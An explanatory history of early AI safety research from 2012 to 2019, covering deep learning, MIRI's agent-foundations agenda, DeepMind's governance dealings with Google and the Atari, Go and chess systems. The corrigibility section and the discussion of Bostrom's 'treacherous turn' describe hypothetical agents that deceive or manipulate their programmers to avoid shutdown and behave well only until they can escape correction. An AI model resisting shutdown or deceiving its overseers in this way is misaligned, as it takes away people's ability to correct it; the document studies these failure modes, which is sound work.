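# The deep-learning turn and the beginnings of empirical AI safety research, 2012 to 2019

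## What was AI safety research before it experimented on learning systems?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how AI systems could cause serious unintended harm and how to prevent it. Much of the field concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. In the early 2010s, the few researchers who worried about very advanced AI came mostly from philosophy, mathematics and theoretical computer science, and they produced arguments and theorems. By 2019, researchers at several AI laboratories were training machine-learning systems, observing how they failed and testing remedies. This shift happened because neural networks, one family of AI methods, began to work far better after 2012 than most experts had expected.

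### Learning from examples and learning from reward

In machine learning, the programmer writes a procedure that uses data to find a rule for solving a task, rather than writing the rule directly. One such rule is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the total on (in many networks, only if it is above zero). If the input is a photograph, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel and the last layer gives a score for every possible label, such as "leopard" or "cherry". The weights start out random, so the first scores are useless.

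Supervised learning improves a network's weights using examples labeled with the right answer. The computer runs a picture of a leopard through the network, compares the scores with the correct label, and uses an algorithm called backpropagation to work out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would have brought the scores closer to the label. It then adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats the process with millions of pictures, without anyone writing down what a leopard looks like.

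In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called the agent learns from rewards instead of right answers. The agent takes an action in its current state, and its environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time.

In a simple example of reinforcement learning (RL), a robot starts on the first square of a four-square corridor, with a charger on the last. The state is the robot's square, the actions are left and right, and the reward is 1 for reaching the charger and 0 for every other step. At first the robot moves at random. When it eventually reaches the charger, the learning procedure raises the estimated value of the move that led there, then of the move before that. If the designer also wants short routes, the reward can be multiplied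 by 0.9 for each step of delay. Going right is then worth 1 from the third square, 0.9 from the second and 0.81 from the first. Once the robot has learned these values, its policy is to go right everywhere. A short table can hold the values for a corridor, but no table is large enough when the state is a camera image. Deep RL instead uses a neural network to estimate the values or pick the actions. In either case the designer writes the reward function, the formula that scores the agent, and training pushes the score up whether or not the formula captures what the designer wanted.

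### The ImageNet result of 2012

A contest in labelling photographs turned the field towards neural networks. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a republication of their 2012 paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) described the winning system, later known as AlexNet. They trained a network with 60 million weights on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, which took five or six days on two graphics processors. Each system had five guesses per photograph, and an error meant that none of the five was right. Their entry had an error rate of 15.3%, and the runner-up had 26.2%. The winning figure came from averaging seven networks, two of which had extra training data. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, so the averaging explains only a small part of the lead.

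The margin mattered because Krizhevsky and colleagues had achieved it with a general learning procedure, when most vision researchers believed that a person who understood the task had to design a vision system by hand. A leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, on the grounds that a learned network gave no insight into how to design such a system. The experiments by Krizhevsky and colleagues all suggested that faster processors and more data would improve the results further, and they did. Computer vision switched to deep networks within a year or two, and by 2015 the error rate had fallen by another factor of three.

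Companies competed to hire deep-learning researchers. Hinton had founded a three-person firm with Krizhevsky and Sutskever, and in December 2012 he auctioned it. According to the journalist Cade Metz in *Genius Makers*, Hinton ran the sale from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe and took bids by email from Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, a two-year-old London start-up. Google won, paying $44 million according to a blog of the company 3M, and the University of Toronto announced the sale in March 2013 in *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013). Peter Norvig of Google told MIT Technology Review that the company had also offered Hinton the chance to run models a hundred times bigger than anyone else's. The machine-learning researcher Mikio Braun (2014) wrote on his blog that Facebook had hired LeCun to head a research centre and that Amazon had opened a laboratory with offices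 in three cities. By 2015 technology giants were spending about $8.5 billion a year on AI deals, four times the figure for 2010, according to data from the firm Quid in *The Economist* article *Million-dollar babies* (2016).

### Superintelligence and the agent foundations agenda

Research on the dangers of advanced AI had other roots. Its best-known statement from these years is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom defined a superintelligent system as one smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He argued that such a system could be dangerous even if it did not hate people or long for power. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) restated the argument in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and people are using many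 of the resources within reach. An agent with almost any goal therefore has a reason to take those resources and to deceive or resist operators who might change its goal. Greater intelligence would not solve this problem, because an agent can understand what its makers intended and still not pursue it, just as people know that sex evolved for reproduction and still use contraceptives.

Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves as its makers wish until it is strong enough to escape correction. If that is possible, good behaviour during testing is weak evidence of good behaviour later, which limits what experiments in the following decade could show about safety.

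Soares and Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Their paper was MIRI's research agenda, published with six supporting papers in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). They later revised the text as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and "agent foundations" became the name for this kind of work, the mathematical study of idealised agents. The agenda set three challenges: to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, to give it beneficial goals, and to make it help its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes.

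An engineer would not have recognised much of the work under these headings as safety research. In one problem, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player in this game gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and so betrays, even though the copy will make the same move. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a decision theory that gets such cases right, because a real agent would often deal with others who can predict it.

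MIRI explained how it chose its problems in a July 2015 post, *MIRI's Approach*. It asked what would remain unsolved if the task were far easier. For example, even with a computer the size of Jupiter, nobody could write a program to pursue the simple goal of making as much diamond as possible. Researchers did know, in principle, how to solve any RL problem with unlimited computing power: try every possible program as a hypothesis about the environment, keep those that fit the observations, and choose the actions with the highest predicted reward. But that method treats the world as a box that emits a score, and if the agent can tamper with the box, its best plan is probably to rig the score. A diamond-maker would have to identify the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and no one knew how to specify that. MIRI cited chess as a precedent for its approach. In 1950 Claude Shannon described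 how a computer could play perfectly by searching every line of play. No machine can carry out the full search, but practical chess programs, including the one that beat the world champion 46 years later, build on his ideas.

### Would a utility maximiser let itself be switched off?

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) is the clearest example of this style among the six supporting papers. It called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, and it studied the crudest correction, an off switch. The agent in the paper is an expected-utility maximiser, which means that it has a utility function that gives every outcome a number, and it picks the action with the highest average number, weighted by probability. For almost any such function, an agent achieves less if it is shut down than if it keeps running, so it has a reason to keep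 people away from the switch even if it has no fear of death.

Soares and colleagues studied whether a better utility function could remove an agent's incentive to resist shutdown. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. They wanted a function that would make the agent shut down after a press but give it no incentive to prevent or cause one. Any helpers or successors the agent built would also have to obey the button, and the agent would otherwise do its normal task.

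The obvious attempt scores the agent on the normal task if nobody presses the button and gives it a fixed reward, *c*, for shutting down if somebody does. This can give the agent a reason to manipulate its programmers, as an invented example shows. Let the task be worth 10 and the chance of a press be one half, so that acting honestly is worth 5 + 0.5*c*. Suppose the agent can give up 1 unit of the task to deceive the programmers and cut the chance of a press to one in ten. Deception is then worth 8.1 + 0.1*c*, which beats honesty whenever *c* is below 7.75. Suppose it can instead give up 1 unit to alarm them and raise the chance to nine in ten. That is worth 0.9 + 0.9*c*, which beats honesty whenever *c* is above 10.25. Honesty scores highest when *c* is between 7.75 and 10.25, but this range shrinks as the agent has to give up less of the task to manipulate them. If it gives up only 0.1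 units, the range is 9.775 to 10.025.

So the payoff has to track the value of carrying on, whatever that turns out to be. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, a co-author of the paper, had proposed a way to do this under the name of utility indifference. After a press, the agent receives its shutdown utility plus a correction:

correction = (expected task utility if there is no press) − (expected shutdown utility if there is a press)

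The last term cancels what the agent expects from shutting down, which makes both branches worth the same, so the agent will not accept even a small loss to change the chance that the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues proved this for their version of the scheme, but they also showed that the scheme fails because the same equality leaves the agent with no reason to keep the button working. If the agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site, it will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines stop on command.

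A stranger fault is that the agent may arrange for its own button to be pressed. If a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails, an agent that merely watches expects 5. It could also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10, and the correction guarantees the same 10 after a press. The agent therefore builds the arm. In effect, it chooses as if the button will never be pressed, so it treats arranging a press in every bad case as a way to prevent bad cases.

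The researchers also doubted simpler repairs. They argued that explicit penalties for deception would give a system an incentive to search for deceptions that the definition misses, and that nobody should run code that does this, even if they expect the search to fail. They left the problem unsolved. Philosophers and computer scientists have since proposed other designs, and research on the problem continues in decision theory.

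The theorems hold for the agent in the model. How far they apply to a real machine depends on whether it weighs outcomes in the same way and knows enough about its button to include it in its plans. AlexNet labeled pictures and did no planning, and the robot in the corridor has no representation of a switch. Soares and colleagues likewise wrote that it is easy to make a simple agent shut down, and that the difficulty begins only when an agent can consider disabling the switch or manipulating the people near it.

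### Why there were no experiments

There was no laboratory work mainly because an agent built in 2015 would not have resisted being switched off, so experiments on it would have revealed nothing about the kind of agent that worried researchers. MIRI said its task was daunting partly because it had no smarter-than-human machine to work with. On the web page for its research agenda, it added that little was known about how such machines would be designed, so it concentrated on basic concepts and theory.

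MIRI said it did not know whether advanced AI would use neural networks, and it looked for results that would be useful under any architecture. But its researchers doubted that safety work on present systems would carry over to advanced ones. In a later talk at Google, which MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Soares compared present and advanced systems to aeroplanes and rockets. The same physics governs both, but rockets explode far more often than aeroplanes crash, because rockets work under greater stress and small faults do more damage.

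MIRI's researchers also distrusted testing as such. Their favourite example was a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One winning design produced no signal of its own but used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up oscillations from nearby computers. This could not have happened in a simulation that contained only the parts the engineers thought relevant, so no amount of simulated testing would have revealed it. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that extensive tests were not enough without a formal understanding of why a system should behave well. However, the example was itself a real experiment on a real search procedure, and the problem came to light because Bird and Layzell ran it.

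A reader made a similar objection in the discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda* on the web forum LessWrong. He doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before the capability it concerned, and said that even a primitive prototype had been immensely valuable to his own thinking about safety. Soares and Fallenstein had already granted that their work might prove irrelevant, but argued that all work done in advance runs this risk and that waiting was worse. That is a good argument for starting early but a weaker one for starting with idealised maximisers, because people who do not know how future systems will be built cannot know whether this idealisation will fit them.

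MIRI had three researchers in mid-2015. A year later, in *New paper* (2016), it announced a second agenda, on machine-learning systems, and planned to spend about half of its research time on it. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Soares invited people who wanted to see the old confusions attacked with "software and experimentation".

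## What safety commitments did DeepMind seek from Google, and what came of them?

DeepMind, the London start-up that bid for Hinton's firm in 2012, wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Its founders worried about who would control such a machine, and when they sold the company to Google in 2014, they asked for limits on what Google could do with their work. For years afterwards, they tried to make sure Google could not undo those limits.

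### The founding of DeepMind

At 13, Demis Hassabis was the world's second-best chess player of his age. He wrote a best-selling computer game as a teenager and later ran a games studio, which he closed in 2005. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, because he thought AI should use the brain's general methods of processing information. There he met Shane Legg, a New Zealander who was also determined to build AGI. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a friend from Hassabis's school years.

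Legg had already spoken in public about where intelligent machines might lead. His doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence, according to a conference biography, TEDAI's *Shane Legg*. On 31 October 2009 he gave a talk of the same title to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. Lecture List advertised it as a UK Transhumanist Association event. His last slide set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. David Wood (2009) wrote in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* that this ending deserved a lot of attention. A year later Legg helped found DeepMind to try to build intelligent machines.

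DeepMind's funding came from people with similar interests. In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference run by the organisation that later renamed itself MIRI. According to Hal Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, in the magazine 1843, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the event. Thiel invested £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised. Other investors included Elon Musk, who ran the rocket company SpaceX, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The company was officially founded on 15 November 2010, and its stated mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Its main method was reinforcement learning in games, which later produced the Go program AlphaGo.

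### What Google agreed to in 2014

Facebook also held serious talks to buy DeepMind in late 2013, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m*, but these failed, and Google announced its own purchase in January 2014. Reports of the price differ. eWeek's *Google Adds Yet Another AI Acquisition in UK’s DeepMind* (2014) gave about $400 million in cash, Mobile Marketing Magazine $500 million and Hodson $600 million. Even the lowest figure is about nine times what Google had paid for Hinton's three-person firm.

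DeepMind was in a position to bargain with Google. Hodson reported that it had plenty of cash and planned to pay for its research by designing games, and that Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the sale. He wanted Google's money and computing power without giving up control, so DeepMind was to stay in London and operate as a separate entity.

Two of the conditions concerned safety and ethics. Hassabis has said the acquisition agreement ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left the company in June 2026, quotes him to that effect in his essay *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board.

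Hodson wrote that the ethics board rested on a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies signed in the year before the sale. Senior barristers in London had drafted it. By his account, it gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. One anonymous source told him that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing against Google, and a second anonymous source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

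If Hodson's sources were right, the founders had won a remarkable concession, but the board's power covered only a technology that did not yet exist. It gave the founders no say over the products DeepMind could build in the meantime. Nobody would learn whether a court would enforce it until someone built AGI and the two sides disagreed about what to do with it. They might also disagree about whether a given system was AGI.

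### The ethics board and Project Mario

*The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, follows the negotiations after the sale. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, and he also relies heavily on interviews with other participants. People who lost a negotiation have reason to remember fighting hard for a good cause. Hassabis was also still a senior Google executive when he spoke to Mallaby, which gave him a reason to be gentle with his employer. The book's dates and proposed terms are therefore more reliable than its account of anyone's motives.

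In Mallaby's account, the ethics and safety board met at SpaceX in August 2015 and reached no agreement. Four months later, Musk helped found OpenAI, a rival laboratory. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book, Suleyman was the DeepMind founder most eager to press Google for such a board.

DeepMind's leaders then sought a new structure, in talks known as Project Mario. They proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company Alphabet and three independent members. On a simple majority vote, each company would have needed two of the independents to outvote the other, so a great deal would have depended on who chose them. The board would also have taken real power from Alphabet, which owned DeepMind outright and could otherwise overrule it on anything.

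The plan reached a term sheet in 2016. This document lists the main points of a deal before lawyers write the contract, and it usually leaves either side free to walk away. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected. DeepMind's leaders also drew up a plan to raise $5 billion from outside the company, which would have made them less dependent on Alphabet's money.

An independent DeepMind would have needed a lot of money to cover its losses. The company lost £282 million in 2017, when it spent £200 million on staff. Much of its income came from other Alphabet companies, which paid it £54 million that year. By 2019 the annual loss was £477 million, or about $660 million. At that rate, $5 billion would have lasted about seven and a half years, or less if DeepMind had to pay market prices for the computing power it got from Google.

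*DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, an article in The Verge based on Parmy Olson's report in The Wall Street Journal, summarised how the talks ended. The founders had suggested giving DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit, arguing that no single corporation should control powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had invested. In late April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over. A council made up mostly of senior Google executives would review its future work. DeepMind's spokesperson said that the company had explored different structures over the years and still had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support.

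These negotiations cast doubt on the claim by Hodson's source that the 2014 agreement gave DeepMind solid legal protection. If the founders already had firm control of their most important technology, they had less reason to spend years asking for a new board, a new legal form and outside money. They may have wanted to extend a strong but narrow agreement to the rest of their work, or the agreement may have been weaker than the source believed.

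### A review panel without powers

DeepMind also tried outside oversight on a smaller scale, in health care. In February 2016 Suleyman set up a division called DeepMind Health to build Streams, a program that would warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. The work required confidential hospital records, so he appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology. He also promised in writing that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services.

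One panel member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that Bracken feared the panel was window-dressing and asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and that Suleyman scoffed at the idea. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, defended it, saying its members owed no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly, which company directors usually cannot do.

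In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind Health, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent and that Google could not use the patient data for its other products. The following year Google reportedly dissolved the panel that reviewed DeepMind Health (Engadget, *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*). The panel could not stop Google from taking over the division or closing the panel itself, though Huppert had a point about openness, since published criticism can embarrass a company into changing course.

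### The technical safety team

Meanwhile DeepMind was building a research team that treated safety as a technical problem. Even when a governing board controls who may use a system and for what, the system may not do what its users intend. The team's job was to find out how learning agents go wrong and to design training methods that prevent it. Legg, the founder closest to this research, went on to lead what the company now calls its Technical AGI Safety team.

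The team worked by experiment, which set it apart from MIRI. In December 2017, David Meyer reported in *Alphabet's DeepMind Is Using Games to Discover If Artificial Intelligence Can Break Free* that DeepMind was testing whether AI systems can learn to cheat. The agents played simple games and could not escape, but a researcher could watch an agent misbehave and then change its training. The team also worked with OpenAI on agents that learn their reward function from human feedback. Its papers on human preferences, shutdown and side effects reported some of the best-known safety experiments of the decade.

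The safety team grew while the plans for a board failed, perhaps because the team needed salaries and computers from Google but did not need Google to give up any power. It was not independent, however. A safety team inside a company can make the company's systems more reliable, but it cannot overrule the company about how to use them. Researchers at DeepMind also complained to Hodson that their papers had to pass several layers of internal approval before they could submit them to a conference or journal.

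### A seat at the table

Hassabis came to see the failure of the talks as a change in his approach. He told Mallaby that he had first wanted to make safety "trustless", meaning that the safeguards would work without anyone relying on Google's good intentions. He later worked to build "real trust" with Google's leaders instead, so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety question came up.

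Some evidence supports this view. Google paid DeepMind's losses for years and let it stay in London with its own research programme. As late as 2019, Hodson judged that Google had not interfered much, apart from taking over the health division. Hassabis also had some leverage, because many researchers felt more loyal to him than to Google and might have followed him to a competitor. But this leverage depended mainly on the threat that he would leave, and a source told Hodson that Alphabet had postponed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payout. It is also unclear whether the founders had a better option. An independent DeepMind would have had to find money and computers elsewhere, and nothing suggests that Facebook would have accepted stricter terms.

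The military condition best tests how much the seat was worth, because it was specific and Google eventually wanted to break it. In 2018, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, and Hassabis signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2025, Google removed those prohibitions from its principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. According to Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he said that the company's values had not changed and that the benefits of any military use would have to substantially outweigh the risks. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* reported that by then Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to militaries.

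On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War named Google as one of eight companies that had agreed to provide AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Turner had tried to shape Google's terms by writing a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but they never replied to Turner. Google signed a deal that Turner says contains no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and he resigned in June. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in October a research engineer, Sofia Liguori, also left over the company's military contracts.

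Turner concluded that the founders' approach had failed and that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. He has a side in this dispute and relies on press reports for some of the deal's terms. He also concedes that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse. But his main argument does not depend on the details. If Hassabis's influence could not secure one binding limit on the use his own sale agreement had ruled out, it is hard to see when it could secure one.

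The record supports Turner on the commitments. The founders gained influence over research, and the safety team is the best evidence of it. But they never found a way to enforce their conditions on how Google could use the results. A seller can normally sue a buyer who breaks the terms of a sale, but DeepMind's founders had become Google's employees. A board could restrain Google only if Google agreed to give it that power, and Google had little reason to agree once it owned the company.

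Influence that depends on one person's position can also shrink when that position changes. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory, reports to Pichai. The change followed what Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) called a bruising internal fight over defence contracts. Hassabis told staff that he wanted time to influence what comes next because AGI now felt "close at hand". The 2014 agreement was supposed to put AGI under the control of an ethics board.

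## How did the Atari, Go and chess systems work, and did they change forecasts?

In December 2013, a month before Google announced it was buying DeepMind, DeepMind researchers released a preprint about a program that had taught itself to play Atari video games. Over the next four years, DeepMind combined neural networks and reinforcement learning to beat one of the world's best Go players and then the strongest chess program. Some people who worried about advanced AI took these results as a sign that it might arrive sooner than they had expected.

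### Learning Atari games from the screen

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave their agent only the pixels on the screen, the changes in the score and a list of joystick actions. Most earlier successes in reinforcement learning had needed people to pick out the useful features of the screen by hand. About twenty years earlier, a neural network had learned to play backgammon at a superhuman level, but the same method did less well at chess, Go and draughts, so many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case.

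The agent, called a deep Q-network or DQN, estimates the value of each action, meaning the total future reward it can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The network receives the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and returns an estimate for each action. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. It acts entirely at random at the start of training, and the share of random actions falls to one in ten over the first million frames.

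Training relies on a condition that correct values must satisfy, known as the Bellman equation. In a game without chance, it is:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × (highest Q available in s′)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose the network values moving left at 2 and the best action on the next screen at 3, and moving left earns a reward of 1. If γ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so training adjusts the weights to raise the estimate from 2 towards 3.7. The 3 is also an estimate, but such estimates tend to improve as the effect of real rewards spreads back to the moves that led to them.

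This procedure can go wrong if the agent learns from frames in the order it sees them. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and the agent's current behavior determines what it sees next, so an agent that tends to move left will learn mostly about the left side of the screen. Mnih and colleagues therefore used experience replay, storing the most recent million frames and training the network on random samples from them. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance fell severely when DeepMind switched this off in later tests.

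The preprint used the same network and almost the same settings for seven games. The agent looked at every fourth frame, except in Space Invaders, where it looked at every third because the blinking lasers would otherwise have been invisible. On average the agent outscored a human expert at Breakout (168 to 31), Enduro (470 to 368) and Pong (20 to −3). It lost at the other four, including Seaquest, where it scored 1,705 to the expert's 28,010. Mnih and colleagues attributed the worst results to the need for a strategy over a long stretch of play. The expert had practised each game for only about two hours, so the human standard was modest.

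A 2015 paper in *Nature* extended the test to 49 games. DQN beat earlier learning methods at 43 of them and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's level in over half. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, DQN learned a strategy that nobody had programmed, digging a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

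In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and games last longer. Chess programs look several moves ahead and score the positions they reach with a formula that experts helped write, but nobody could write a good enough formula for Go.

Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), who developed a Go program called Fuego, explained how programmers got around this. From a given position, Fuego plays many games to the end with random moves and counts how often each side wins. It then simulates more games for the moves that have done best so far. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, had brought programs to the level of a strong amateur.

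AlphaGo kept the tree search but guided it with neural networks. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained these in stages:

1. A policy network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from 30 million positions on an online Go server. It guessed the move correctly 57% of the time, while the best earlier system managed 44%.
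2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. It received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training made the moves from won games more likely. The improved copy beat the original in over 80% of games.
3. A value network learned to predict the winner from a position. Its training data were 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, because a network trained on whole games had memorised the results.

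To choose a move, AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree, each time picking the one with the highest sum of two numbers. The first is the average result of earlier simulations through that move. The second is a bonus proportional to the policy network's probability for the move divided by one plus the number of earlier visits. The bonus directs the search to moves a strong player might consider, and it shrinks as the program examines them. When the search reaches a new position, the value network scores it, and a fast, crude policy plays the game out to the end. AlphaGo averages the two results and uses them to update the average for every move on the path. After thousands of simulations, it plays the move it has visited most.

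AlphaGo used its policy network to avoid examining every move and its value network to avoid relying entirely on games simulated to the end. The search worked better with the policy network trained to imitate human players than with the stronger one trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, the first time a program had defeated a professional on the full board without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul. Google DeepMind says more than 200 million people watched the match.

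### Removing human knowledge

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that the system also combined the policy and value networks into one and no longer used simulated endings. The main change was to train the network on the results of the tree search, which usually finds better moves than the network suggests on its own. The program played against itself using the search, and training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. Each improvement in the network strengthened the next round of searches.

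The program began with random play. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 in a match. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60–0 online against top professionals, by 89–11. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted human moves better but lost to the self-taught player.

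AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described the system in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They gave it the rules of each game and trained a separate copy for each with almost the same settings. AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo in under two. In matches of 100 games, it won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish, won 90 and lost eight against Elmo, and beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 to 40.

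The two programs in the chess match ran on unequal hardware. AlphaZero used four of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, while Stockfish used 64 processor threads and one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. The exact margin therefore matters less than the fact that a general method had matched decades of specialised work. The training times also depended on using 5,000 TPUs to generate practice games, since four hours on that many chips is equivalent to more than two years on one.

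By 2019, similar methods worked in games with hidden information and real-time play. OpenAI Five learned the team game Dota 2 through self-play and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which first imitated human players and then trained against versions of itself, reached the top league of StarCraft II that October.

### Did anyone see it coming?

Silver and colleagues wrote in the first AlphaGo paper that experts had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. Ten years later, Hassabis (2026) repeated in *From games to biology and beyond* that the win came a decade before many experts thought possible. The evidence for this is thin, because two of the three works the AlphaGo paper cited for the claim dated from 2000 and 2002, and a forecast of "at least a decade" in either would have been correct.

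The third was a 2014 article in *Wired*. A blog post, *The Mystery of Go* (2014), reproduced the key passage. The reporter asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom replied "I think maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions. His estimate was about eight years too late. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, had given a similar answer in 2007. Hsu's date was nearly right, although he expected Monte Carlo methods to play no significant role.

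Other programmers gave vaguer forecasts. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in July 2014 that progress had slowed in recent years but that programs would "eventually" match the best players. They added that nobody had a truly successful way for a program to learn an arbitrary game from its rules, which AlphaZero came close to providing three years later. Under the blog post, a reader, Alex Lamb, asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning on Go. He wanted to see what strategies would emerge but did not expect them to match the best programs. Another reader thought ten more years would be enough but said the date was hard to predict because Go research had so little funding.

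That last remark explains much of the error. The forecasters had watched small teams improve their programs on small budgets. DeepMind had a large team and Google's hardware, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Had forecasters known this was coming, they would have had good reason to predict an earlier date.

Professional players were more surprised than programmers. During the match in Seoul, Lynn reported from Canada that the top professionals, including Lee, had expected an overwhelming human victory. After the first game, Lee said he had never thought he would lose, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player*.

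Some safety writers changed their minds before that match. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, reacted to the Fan Hui result in a post copied to the web forum Hubski. He wrote that people occasionally asked him for signs that little time remained before advanced AI, and that this result was one, unlike Deep Blue's win at chess or robotic cars. He was impressed that networks could play well without any search.

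In March, while AlphaGo was leading Lee, Yudkowsky posted a longer essay, which the Future of Life Institute republished as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016). It discussed the possibility that superhuman play would look evenly matched to human observers until the machine won. Lee then won the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note that the way AlphaGo lost had at least partly invalidated the essay.

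A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* thought Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against neural networks, and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach. MIRI announced its second agenda, on machine-learning systems, the same year, but the timing alone does not prove that AlphaGo was the reason.

### Perfect rules and growing computers

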